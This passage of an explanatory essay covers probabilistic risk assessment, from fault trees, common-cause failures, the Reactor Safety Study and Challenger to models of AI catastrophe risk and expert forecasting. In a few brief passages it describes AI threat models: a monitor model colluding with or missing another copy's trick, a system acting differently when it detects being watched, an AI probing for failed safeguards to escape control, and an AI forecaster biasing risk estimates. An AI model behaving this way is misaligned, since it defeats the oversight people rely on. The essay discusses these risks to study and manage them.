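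0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002,

or 1 in 500. Finding such figures for a technology that nobody has used is a separate difficulty.

### Safeguards that fail together

Multiplying the three figures is correct only if the failures are independent. The general rule, as the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell gives it in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025), is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A).

The company's figure of 0.1 for a failed clean-up probably comes from ordinary trials of its disinfectant. The calculation requires the chance that the clean-up fails when the sensors have missed the microbe, and that chance may be much higher.

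Suppose that the company developed both its sensors and its disinfectant using the same laboratory strain. In 5% of escapes, the microbe has mutated in a way that both hides it from the sensors and protects it from the disinfectant. In the other 95%, the two safeguards fail independently, at the same rates as before. The chance of permanent spread is then

0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.0069,

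which is about three and a half times the earlier answer. Engineers call the mutation a common-cause failure, meaning one cause that defeats several safeguards at once. It adds two new minimal cut sets, a leak with a mutation and contaminated boots with a mutation. Each has only two events in it, and together they account for almost three-quarters of the total risk.

More safeguards may not help much. A third safeguard that fails one time in ten would cut the risk to 0.00069 if the mutation did not affect it, but only to about 0.0052 if the mutation defeated it too. However many safeguards with this weakness the company added, the risk would stay above 0.005, because an escaped mutant would get past all of them.

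Testing each safeguard more carefully on its own would not reveal the problem either. With the mutation included, the sensors miss 24% of escapes and the clean-up fails in 14.5%. A company that measured both figures perfectly and multiplied them would get a risk of about 0.0035, half the true value. Independence is a factual claim about the safeguards that someone has to argue for. Putting two pumps in separate rooms protects them from the same fire, but not from a mistake the engineers made in designing both.

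### Event trees and Bayesian networks

A fault tree works back from the disaster, but an event tree of the same risk works forwards from the escape and branches at each safeguard, so it also includes the outcomes in which the disaster does not happen.

| Outcome | If failures are independent | With the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| No escape | 90% | 90% |
| Sensors catch the escape | 8.0% | 7.6% |
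| Sensors miss it, clean-up works | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Permanent spread | 0.2% | 0.69% |

The shared cause more than triples the chance of disaster but hardly changes anything else. A company that learned only from escapes it had survived would never notice the shared cause, because every escape with the mutation ends in permanent spread. In both columns, the sensors catch about 82% of the escapes the company survives. But it could find the problem in a laboratory by testing its sensors and disinfectant on mutated strains.

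Bayesian networks are a convenient way to handle such dependencies. They have a point for each uncertain fact and arrows from causes to effects, and a table for each point gives its probability under every combination of its direct causes. In the example, arrows would run from the mutation to both the sensors and the clean-up. An analyst can then update the whole network when new evidence arrives. If the company learns that its sensors have missed an escape, the chance that the microbe has mutated rises from 5% to

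0.05 / 0.24 ≈ 21%,

and the chance that the clean-up will fail doubles, from 14.5% to about 29%. The company should therefore trust its disinfectant less as soon as it hears about the sensors.

The tables quickly become large. An event with ten possible causes, each either present or absent, needs 1,024 probabilities unless the analyst makes simplifying assumptions. The arrows are also assumptions. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a review from SaferAI, warns that the structure of such a network can be difficult to validate fully. An analyst who had never thought of the mutation would have left it out of the network.

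### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1957, American officials could estimate the worst damage a reactor accident might do, but they did not think anyone could calculate how likely such an accident was. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, proposed in 1972 that fault trees, more powerful computers and more data from operating plants had made the calculation possible. The calculation took three years, 60 people and about four million dollars, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

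By then, commercial reactors of the relevant kinds had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting their fuel. By the rule of three, this record could show with 95% confidence only that the rate of meltdowns was below about 1.5% per reactor per year. Rasmussen's team wanted to know whether the rate was far lower.

The team started from the fact that a reactor can release a great deal of radioactivity only if its fuel melts. The fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so it will melt if the cooling fails. Two broad kinds of failure could lead to melting. A pipe or valve could fail and let the cooling water escape, and the emergency cooling could then fail too. Or a disturbance such as a power cut could require the reactor to shut down, and the systems for stopping it or removing its heat could fail. The team drew event trees, which traced each starting fault through the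 success or failure of the safety systems and gave thousands of possible accidents. They then used fault trees to work out how likely each system was to fail, from data on pumps, pipes and valves and on mistakes by operators and maintenance crews.

The Reactor Safety Study estimated one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, a rate 300 times lower than the upper limit that could be set from the record alone. To estimate the harm, it used 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and number of people nearby. It put the yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at any of 100 reactors at one in a million, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many. It gave the uncertainty in its accident probabilities as a factor of about five in either direction.

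### The Lewis review

Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine them. The group included past critics and defenders of the study. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues concluded that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more widely. They could not tell whether the estimated chance of a meltdown was too high or low, but they were certain that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

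The reviewers were sure the range was too narrow but did not know which way the estimate was wrong, because they had found errors in both directions and could not weigh them against each other. The team had little data for many of its inputs, used some faulty statistics, and could not properly quantify common-cause failures, which probably pushed the estimate down. But it had also adopted cautious assumptions from the regulators and had not counted the operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which pushed the estimate up.

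A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 illustrates both problems. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the material around some electrical cables. The cables served many safety systems, including the emergency cooling for one of the reactors, so a single fire disabled safeguards that were supposed to back each other up. But the operators cooled the reactor with other pumps, and the fuel did not melt. An analysis would have underestimated the danger if it left out the fire, and overestimated it if it included the fire but not the operators' ingenuity.

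Supporters of the study disputed part of the verdict. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* drew on earlier critiques by EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute. It agreed that the error ranges were too narrow by a factor of 13, but argued that the main estimate was most likely 12 times too high. The NRC sided with the reviewers and withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in January 1979. In a statement quoted by WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, it said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable.

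### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure, as it should have, but then it stuck open and cooling water drained out for more than two hours. The operators thought the valve had closed because they relied on a control room light that showed only whether the valve was receiving power to open. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators turned them down because they believed the reactor had too much water, and about half of the core melted.

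The accident began as a disturbance that required a shutdown, became a small leak of cooling water, and grew worse through human error. Rasmussen's team had identified all three as important contributors to the risk, so in this respect the study was a better guide than its reputation suggested. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was not giving these factors enough weight in its research and regulation. Operators had also had a warning in September 1977, when a valve of the same kind stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the crew also turned down the emergency pumps. That reactor was running at low power, and the crew found the open valve in about twenty minutes.

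The accident gave less support to the study's numbers. The reviewers had counted some 300 reactor-years of experience with the largest commercial reactors. At the study's estimated rate of 1 meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time was about 1.5%. At a rate five times higher, it was about 7%. At a rate 12 times lower than the study's estimate, which the industry's defenders thought most likely, it was only about 1 in 800. One accident cannot establish a rate, and neither of the two plants the study had analysed in detail had the same design as Three Mile Island. Still, the accident makes the more optimistic estimates hard to believe.

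It was also a common-cause failure of a kind that is difficult to put in a tree. Engineers can measure how often a pump fails to start, but it is much harder to foresee that trained operators will turn down working pumps because an instrument has misled them. This one mistaken belief led the operators to defeat the emergency cooling and kept them from looking for the open valve.

The NRC kept using probabilistic risk assessment after losing confidence in the study's numerical estimate. A later NRC booklet on the study's influence describes the method as one of the agency's most powerful tools for regulation.

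### A fault tree for superintelligence

Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute applied fault trees to artificial superintelligence in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development* (2017). In their tree, a catastrophe happens if superintelligence is physically possible, somebody builds it, it gains a decisive strategic advantage, and its actions are unsafe. People could build it directly or build a simpler "seed" AI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent. Its actions are unsafe if its goals would lead to catastrophe and nothing deters it from pursuing them.

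This gives two minimal cut sets, which differ only in how the superintelligence comes about. A ban on self-improving AI would therefore block only one route. Safe goals, effective deterrence, or a world in which no single system could gain a decisive advantage would block both.

Barrett and Baum did not put numbers into this tree, and multiplying separate estimates for its parts would be a mistake. They define a decisive strategic advantage as enough power to achieve complete world domination. A system with that much power would be very hard to deter, so deterrence must be much more likely to fail once the system has the advantage than before. If someone thought deterrence would fail half the time in general but almost always against a system with the advantage, treating the advantage and the failure of deterrence as independent would roughly halve the estimated risk.

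The tree also leaves out time. Barrett and Baum describe a race to develop safety measures before superintelligence. Two societies might be equally likely to develop both eventually, but the one that develops the safety measures second could be destroyed. To represent this, they suggest event trees that give a probability for each year in which a breakthrough might happen.

### Putting numbers on a chain

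Other researchers have put probabilities into a causal model. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents an interactive version of an argument by Joe Carlsmith. In this argument, people have both the ability and strong incentives to build AI systems that can plan and understand their strategic situation. Systems that avoid seeking power in harmful ways are much harder to build than systems that are merely useful, and people deploy harmful ones anyway. These systems then cause a large catastrophe, people fail to stop them from taking over, and humanity permanently loses most of its potential.

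Among researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave probabilities for these steps, the median implied risk was 9.15%. Their answers varied widely, and a distribution fitted to them puts about a tenth of expert opinion above 17% and a twentieth above 27%. Some reviewers were reluctant to accept the division into steps.

Wide disagreement about the total risk comes partly from multiplying moderate disagreements about each step. Someone who gives each of six steps a probability of 80% gets a total of 26%, while someone who gives each 60% gets less than 5%. But splitting the risk into steps also makes it easier to see where they disagree. If most of the gap came from whether people would deploy harmful systems, they could argue about that instead of about doom in general.

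A long chain can also produce a number that is too low. Each step's probability depends on all the earlier steps having happened, and it is easy to forget how much that changes the estimate. For example, AI systems that had already caused a large catastrophe would probably be harder to stop than an average AI system today. The chain also covers only one combination of causes, so the risk from every other combination, such as people deliberately using AI to cause a catastrophe, has to be added.

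### Why AI is harder to break down

Rasmussen's team could draw trees for a reactor because engineers had designed its parts and knew what each was for. Developers train an AI model on data and have no comparable blueprint of how it works inside. Touzet and colleagues think this makes its behaviour fundamentally less predictable than an ordinary engineered system's. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out that conventional risk assessment assumes analysts can identify in advance most of the ways a system might fail. This assumption fits poorly with a general-purpose AI system used in many different settings.

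Much of what developers measure is only one input to a risk model. Tests of whether an AI system can find software vulnerabilities, for example, do not show how likely anyone is to use the system in an attack, whether defenders would stop them, or how much harm would follow. Touzet and colleagues found that existing work usually describes scenarios or estimates quantities, but not both, and often neglects how the probabilities depend on one another. They recommend using fault trees and event trees to map the routes to harm, then methods such as Bayesian networks to estimate the probabilities.

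Dependence between safeguards may be especially serious in AI. If a developer uses one copy of a model to monitor another, the monitor may be unable or unwilling to notice a trick that the other copy is willing to try. Safeguards can also share an assumption. For example, tests before release and monitoring afterwards might both rely on a system being unable to tell when people are watching it.

Working out a risk from its causes is also harder when someone wants a safeguard to fail. An attacker looks for the moment when a safeguard's backup is out of order, and an AI system that wanted to escape control might do the same. If each break-in attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed would be about 63%. But Touzet and colleagues note that attackers learn from their failures, so the chance of success tends to rise from one attempt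 to the next. Against such an opponent, the average failure rate of each safeguard matters less than whether the opponent can exploit any combination of failures.

### An analysis without a probability

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine several ways a catastrophe could begin, including AI systems with harmful goals, misuse by people, failures within organisations, and competition that leads to unsafe deployment. For each, they ask what would have to happen next and what might prevent it. They decline to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They also reject any single formula that multiplies an AI system's capability, autonomy and access, because these matter differently on different routes to catastrophe. For example, a person can do great harm with a system that has very little autonomy.

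Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step needs its own evidence. Showing that AI could cause a financial collapse or a war does not show that it could cause extinction, since people live in many different places and circumstances, and some might survive and adapt. An argument for extinction therefore has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. They add that the same institutions and infrastructure may be needed both to control AI and to recover from a disaster. Losing them would then defeat both safeguards, which is the same problem as with the company's sensors and disinfectant.

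In one of their routes, people could gradually hand over important decisions to AI systems, without any sudden accident, until they can no longer realistically take them back. Barrett and Baum's tree does not include this possibility, and neither does Carlsmith's chain, which contains a large catastrophe.

Declining to give a number is reasonable when nobody could defend one, but people still have to decide whether to go ahead. Touzet and colleagues favour some quantification because it lets people compare risks, set priorities and update their estimates. They also warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. The executive summary of the *Reactor Safety Study*, which compared the risk from reactors with the risk from meteorites, shaped public discussion more than any of the study's event or fault trees, and it was also the part that the NRC withdrew.

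### Causes nobody thought of

A tree can contain only the causes that analysts thought of. Lewis and colleagues fully accepted this objection, writing that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense". An analyst can try to show that the missing causes add little to the risk, but Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that Rasmussen's team had shown this for fires, earthquakes or accidents started by people.

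Missing causes matter most when the calculated risk is low. Suppose that the causes left out of a tree add one percentage point to the risk. A calculated risk of 10% should then be 11%, but a calculated risk of 0.2% should be 1.2%, which is six times as high. A very small result is therefore accurate only if the tree includes nearly every cause, and the whole model could still be wrong. Omissions can also make a risk look too high, as the operators at Browns Ferry showed, so the result is not a guaranteed minimum.

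One way to account for routes to a disaster that nobody has imagined is to find a condition that every route requires. Rasmussen's team could not list every possible reactor accident, but they knew where the radioactive material was, that a large release required the fuel to melt, and what physical conditions would melt it. Arguments about an AI takeover use the requirement for a decisive strategic advantage in a similar way, because no agent or group of agents can take over without the power to do so. But humans could lose control gradually without any agent or group gaining such an advantage, so the argument is weaker for AI than it was for reactors.

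Analysts can also search for risks more systematically. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and others that starts by classifying an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can act on, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors go through these categories one at a time, instead of starting from the scenarios that people already talk about. They trace effects forwards from the system and causes backwards from the harm, which may expose routes to harm that either direction alone would miss. They then place each risk in a broad band and record their assumptions. This makes the search more thorough, but the categories may still be incomplete.

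### What a tree is good for without numbers

Lewis and colleagues recommended using trees even where data are inadequate, as long as analysts state the limits of what they know and do not feel obliged to quantify everything. Rasmussen's team found that the main contributor to the risk of a meltdown in one type of reactor was a problem with check valves, which are supposed to let water flow in only one direction. Engineers had dealt with the problem in those reactors by 1978. This was worth doing whether the chance of a meltdown was 1 in 20,000 or 1 in 2,000.

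A tree without probabilities can also show that a disaster needs fewer failures than people thought. In the microbe example, the company believed that three things had to go wrong, but once the analyst adds the mutation, two are enough. The analyst can see that the safeguards are not really separate without knowing how common the mutation is. But the shortest combination is not always the most dangerous. If the mutation occurred in only one escape in a thousand, it would add very little to the risk, and the company would do better to improve its ordinary sensors. It would need at least a rough probability to make that choice.

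The tree does show the company which probability to measure. The company should find out in the laboratory which mutated strains its sensors miss, and test the disinfectant on those. Another hundred trials on the laboratory strain would not help much. An AI developer with two monitoring systems can similarly test the second one on behaviour that the first one missed.

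## Where do the numbers come from when the technology is new?

The company with the outdoor tank needs probabilities before it can combine them in a fault tree. The 20% chance that its sensors miss an escape was only an illustration. In a real project, that figure would have to come from a test, a record of something similar, or somebody's judgement. Models of a new technology usually need six kinds of input, and people can learn something about each before the technology is in general use.

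| Input | In the microbe example | What could measure it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| How often the hazard arises | How often the microbe escapes | Pressure tests on the tank, and spill records from similar plants |
| How much the technology adds | How much more harm the engineered microbe does than a natural one | A trial that compares the two under the same conditions |
| Chance of detection | How often the sensors notice an escape | Deliberate releases of a harmless marked strain |
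| Time available and time needed | How soon the microbe spreads too far, and how long the clean-up takes | Growth experiments and unannounced drills |
| Dependence between safeguards | Whether one mutation defeats both the sensors and the disinfectant | Tests of each safeguard on cases that the other missed |
| Scale of loss | The damage if the microbe spreads for good | Records of smaller invasions, and ecological models |

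Analysts often include response time only as part of a single probability that the clean-up fails, which hides how sensitive that probability is to the colony's growth rate. Suppose that an escaped colony covers 10 square metres and doubles in area every five days, and that the company can clean up about a hectare (10,000 square metres). The colony needs ten doublings to outgrow the clean-up, which gives the company 50 days. If the sensors take 20 days to notice the colony and the crew needs another 25, the company has five days to spare. If the colony doubles every four days instead, the company has only 40 days and still needs 45.

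The scale of loss is hard to measure because the largest losses have not happened. Researchers sometimes assume a rule for how quickly losses become rarer as they grow, and extend it beyond the record. Beard and colleagues cite estimates of deaths from biological attacks that assume a power law, in which the chance that an event kills more than x people is proportional to

x^(−α).

Events at least 10,000 times as deadly are 10,000 times rarer if α is 1, but only 100 times rarer if α is 0.5. A short record of small attacks may not show which value is right, so the estimated frequency of the largest attacks could be wrong by a factor of 100.

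### Testing the parts

Tests of single components are usually the cheapest source of numbers. If the company releases a marked strain 300 times and its sensors miss it 60 times, the miss rate is about 20%, give or take 5 percentage points. Rasmussen's team used similar data on pumps and valves in its fault trees. The result holds only under the test conditions, but the company knows what those conditions were.

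NASA's managers had little evidence for their estimate of the Space Shuttle's reliability. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the loss of *Challenger* in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and managers, who Feynman said had a "fantastic faith in the machinery," gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

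NASA managers could not have drawn their figure of 1 failure in 100,000 flights from the flight record. Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss before the Challenger accident, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12% per flight. By the rule of three, NASA would have needed some 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' figure. It could instead have built up an estimate from the failure rates of the parts, but it had resisted doing so. "Statistics don't count for anything," the agency's former head of reliability said, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989). The congressional auditors at GAO later reported that, after the accident, the National Research Council told NASA it relied too heavily on qualitative assessments and should make more use of quantitative ones.

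The shuttles flew 135 times, and NASA lost two of them, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. If the chance of loss had been 1 in 100,000 on each flight, the probability of losing at least two would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been about 39%. Accounts differ on the managers' figure. A NASA director told the Los Angeles Times that the agency's estimate before *Challenger* had been 1 in 10,000, but even at that rate the probability of losing at least two would have been about 1 in 11,000.

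The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was much closer, although two losses are consistent with any constant rate between roughly 1 in 560 and 1 in 19. The real rate also changed as NASA learned from its flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, a later NASA analysis, used 30 years of flights to recalculate the risk at each stage of the programme, beginning with the first launch. Its results are useful to the designers of the next spacecraft, but they were not available to the first shuttle crew.

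### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

Many hazards existed before the technology that might make them worse. People could plan a biological attack before they had AI, so an analyst who attributes the whole danger to AI will overestimate what restricting it would achieve. To measure how much a technology adds to a danger, researchers can give it to some people, chosen at random, and withhold it from the rest.

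*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, help beginners with the kinds of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and were given goals but no instructions on how to reach them. They worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

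The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

Too few people succeeded for the comparison to show much by itself. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so LLMs might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculated that, at the rate they actually saw in the internet group, their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

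The researchers combined the results of all five tasks in the trial and estimated that LLMs multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main one, so it deserves less weight, but other results also suggest that LLMs helped. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the LLM group completed the step, and people with LLMs grew cells successfully about six days sooner. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, concluded that a large effect was unlikely but that there were signs of modest help.

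An analyst could put 1.42, with its range, into a risk model as an estimate of how much mid-2025 LLMs helped beginners in a fully equipped laboratory. It would be a poor estimate for an attacker with a biology degree, or for one who first had to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, since the trial did not include those steps.

The trial's result is also a poor estimate for later models. OpenAI released GPT-5 only in the last weeks of the trial, and the results came out six months after the last session. Users also get better at asking LLMs for help, and 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that current AI could do.

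Success at a chain of tasks can also rise abruptly when AI improves at the hardest one. In the trial, LLMs often gave people the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Suppose that beginners succeed at three tasks 70%, 15% and 50% of the time, independently of one another. They complete all three in

0.7 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.053,

or about 5% of cases. If a new model stops making such mistakes and the middle figure rises to 45%, the total triples to about 16%, although nothing else has improved. Researchers would need to repeat the trial on new models to see whether this had happened.

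### Turning test scores into risk

Developers can test each new model much more quickly on a benchmark, a fixed set of scored questions or tasks. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, scored 43.8% on a test of practical virology problems and beat 94% of expert virologists, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026). Yet a group of beginners with access to o3 did not do significantly better than a group without it.

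Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. An expert could avoid some of these problems, so the benchmark may be a better guide to what a trained biologist could do with the model than to what a beginner could do.

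Earlier studies were more like benchmarks than laboratory work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes an exercise by RAND, an American research institute, in which 45 people planned a biological attack. Those with an LLM and the internet did not produce significantly better plans than those with the internet alone. The exercise measured planning, but an attacker needs more than a workable plan.

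Jackson and colleagues describe a method, by Malcolm Murray and others, for turning benchmark scores into an estimate of risk. Analysts first use historical data to estimate what the risk would be without AI. They then show experts an AI model's benchmark scores and ask how much an AI with those scores would change each number in the risk model. The experts' answers become probability distributions, and a computer samples from them thousands of times to produce a range for the total harm.

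A companion study applied this method to cyberattacks and asked whether AI changes the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, their chance of success at each step, or the damage they do. Modest changes can multiply. If AI makes attackers 20% more numerous, has each attack 50% more often, and raises their success rate by 30% and the damage by 10%, the expected harm grows by a factor of

1.2 × 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.1 ≈ 2.6.

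The experts' answers are the weakest part of the estimate, because nobody has measured how a given score changes an attacker's chance of success. The four changes may also be related. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, but Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent. Estimating the relationships is laborious, since 5 inputs form 10 pairs and 10 inputs form 45.

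The risk without AI will also become harder to estimate. As people use AI for more of their ordinary work, incident records will contain fewer attacks that certainly did not involve it. Researchers may then have to recruit people and keep AI from them, as Hong and colleagues did by blocking LLMs on the control group's devices and network.

### Asking experts

M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends taking probabilities from data whenever possible and from expert judgement where there are no data. If there are no real experts either, he advises analysts to settle for an order of magnitude or upper and lower bounds. Some questions about advanced AI may belong in this last group, because few people know both how AI systems behave and how, for example, a biological attack would unfold.

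Expert elicitation is a structured way to obtain probabilities from specialists. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) strongly recommends one form of it, the Delphi technique, to AI developers. Experts first answer separately. A facilitator then circulates their answers and reasons without names, and the experts revise their estimates. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. The paper also suggests cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how much one event would change the probability of another. The microbe company could use it to estimate how often the clean-up would fail after the sensors had missed an escape, although a laboratory test would be better.

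Experts are well calibrated if events they rate as 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. A facilitator can check this with questions whose answers are known. Morgan summarises 21 studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer. The answer should have fallen outside the range only 2% of the time, but it consistently did so more often.

Specialists are also too sure of their estimates in their own fields. In 2009–10, seven energy experts gave probability distributions for the cost of solar electricity in 2030. By 2019 the price was already outside all seven distributions. For more than two decades, physicists' recommended ranges for the speed of light did not include the value they accept today. Physicists can be too sure of something they measure repeatedly, so specialists should give very wide ranges for a technology that nobody has used.

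The laboratory trial provided an unusual chance to check forecasts about AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 people to predict its result beforehand. The forecasters included biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts.

| Median forecast of people completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
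|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All the groups expected LLMs to help more than they did, and the virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, overestimated the most. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But there were only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and this was one trial. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes an earlier study of economic development programmes, in which superforecasters and academic specialists made about equally accurate best guesses two to nine years ahead.

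Parry and colleagues also mention that AI's benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. People therefore seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and overestimated how much it would help beginners in practice. An analyst cannot correct both errors by raising or lowering every forecast.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. After they saw the trial's results, their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a later trial found that LLMs made beginners five times as successful, they would raise it to 0.7%. Such conditional forecasts are a sensible use of elicitation, because the forecasters commit in advance to how a measurement would change their estimates. Their estimates also moved closer together,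 but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so some may have moved towards the others' forecasts by imitation.

Since experts are scarce and expensive, some researchers ask LLMs for estimates instead. Jackson and colleagues report some promising results, but caution that this means using AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems, and that a more capable system might bias its answers. The accuracy of AI forecasters is also disputed. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several models had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the comparison used superforecasters' answers from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the question, but its objection is fair.

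### Writing the disaster before pricing it

Experts can only estimate the probability of events that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that teams of writers regularly invent detailed AI catastrophes, and that insurance underwriters then estimate how often each would happen and how much it would cost. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the writers would use the underwriters' questions to improve the next set of scenarios.

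Their precedent is an exercise that the US government sets for insurers. In 2024 it asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, and it specified the time, the wind and the amount of material. No such attack had happened, but the insurers knew which buildings and workers they covered, so they could work out the claims.

The calculation starts from a standard insurance model, in which the total loss over a period is the number of events multiplied by the average loss per event. If a type of catastrophe happens on average once every 50 years and costs $20 billion, the expected loss is $400 million a year. But the chance of a decade without one is about 82%, so an insurer who relied only on the last ten years would usually estimate the loss at zero. An insurer who had imagined the event would at least have a reason to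 look for its rate.

The Atlanta exercise supports only half of the proposal, because the government asked the insurers what the bomb would cost them, not how likely it was. Underwriters have no claims history for an AI catastrophe, so they would still have to estimate its frequency using expert judgement. Carpenter and colleagues show in a mathematical model that the process can improve on estimates based on past events alone, but they have not tested it against real outcomes.

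They do want to keep the writers and underwriters independent, which should help with one common error. Each detail added to a story makes it less probable, because more things have to be true, but often makes it feel more convincing. A writer who has spent weeks on a scenario is therefore a bad judge of its probability.

### Whether to use a number at all

Some critics think governments should ignore the most prominent numbers about AI, which are estimates of the probability that it will cause human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to cite past cases, but nothing comparable to human extinction by AI has happened. The second is to use a reliable theory, as physicists do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has one for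 AI. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, but forecasters disagree enormously.

In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of AI causing human extinction before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

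Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record would not show whom to trust. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who does too, but never gives a figure below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. With a common scoring rule, the average difference in their scores is around 0.0001, while the random error in that difference after N forecasts is about

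√(0.1/N).

N has to reach roughly 100 million before this error is small enough for the better forecaster to stand out reliably.

That number depends on how they set up the comparison, in which the forecasters predict different events, most of them not rare. A more direct test would look only at rare events. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the rule of three suggests that 1% is too high. The objection that skill may not transfer is harder to answer, because a forecaster could do well on 300 questions about elections and epidemics and still have no insight into superintelligence.

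Their case is partly about legitimacy. A government that restricts what people may do should be able to explain why, and citing a median forecast of 3% does not explain it. They favour policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates, and they accept forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, because people can check them.

Defenders of forecasting reply that refusing to state a number does not remove it from the decision. Suppose a policy would cost $100 billion and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion. If only the money matters, the policy is worth adopting when it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than

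100 billion / 100 trillion = 0.1 percentage points.

A government that rejects the policy because of its cost is acting as though the reduction would be smaller than that, even if no one has written the figure down. People also attach very different probabilities to words such as "negligible", so using them can hide disagreements. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented under their essay that someone who distrusts all such estimates cannot be confident of this one either.

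The reply shows that a decision implies a probability, but not that anyone's estimate is good enough to settle the decision. Suppose the policy would cut the risk by a tenth. Someone who put the catastrophe at 3% would expect a reduction of 0.3 percentage points and adopt the policy, while someone who put it at 0.38% would expect a reduction of 0.038 points and reject it. The disagreement between the two groups in the tournament is therefore large enough to reverse the choice, and averaging their answers would hide this. Writing the numbers down at least helps the government see what it would have to learn, including how much the policy would reduce the risk, which can't be learned from a forecast of the total risk.

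### Choosing what to measure first

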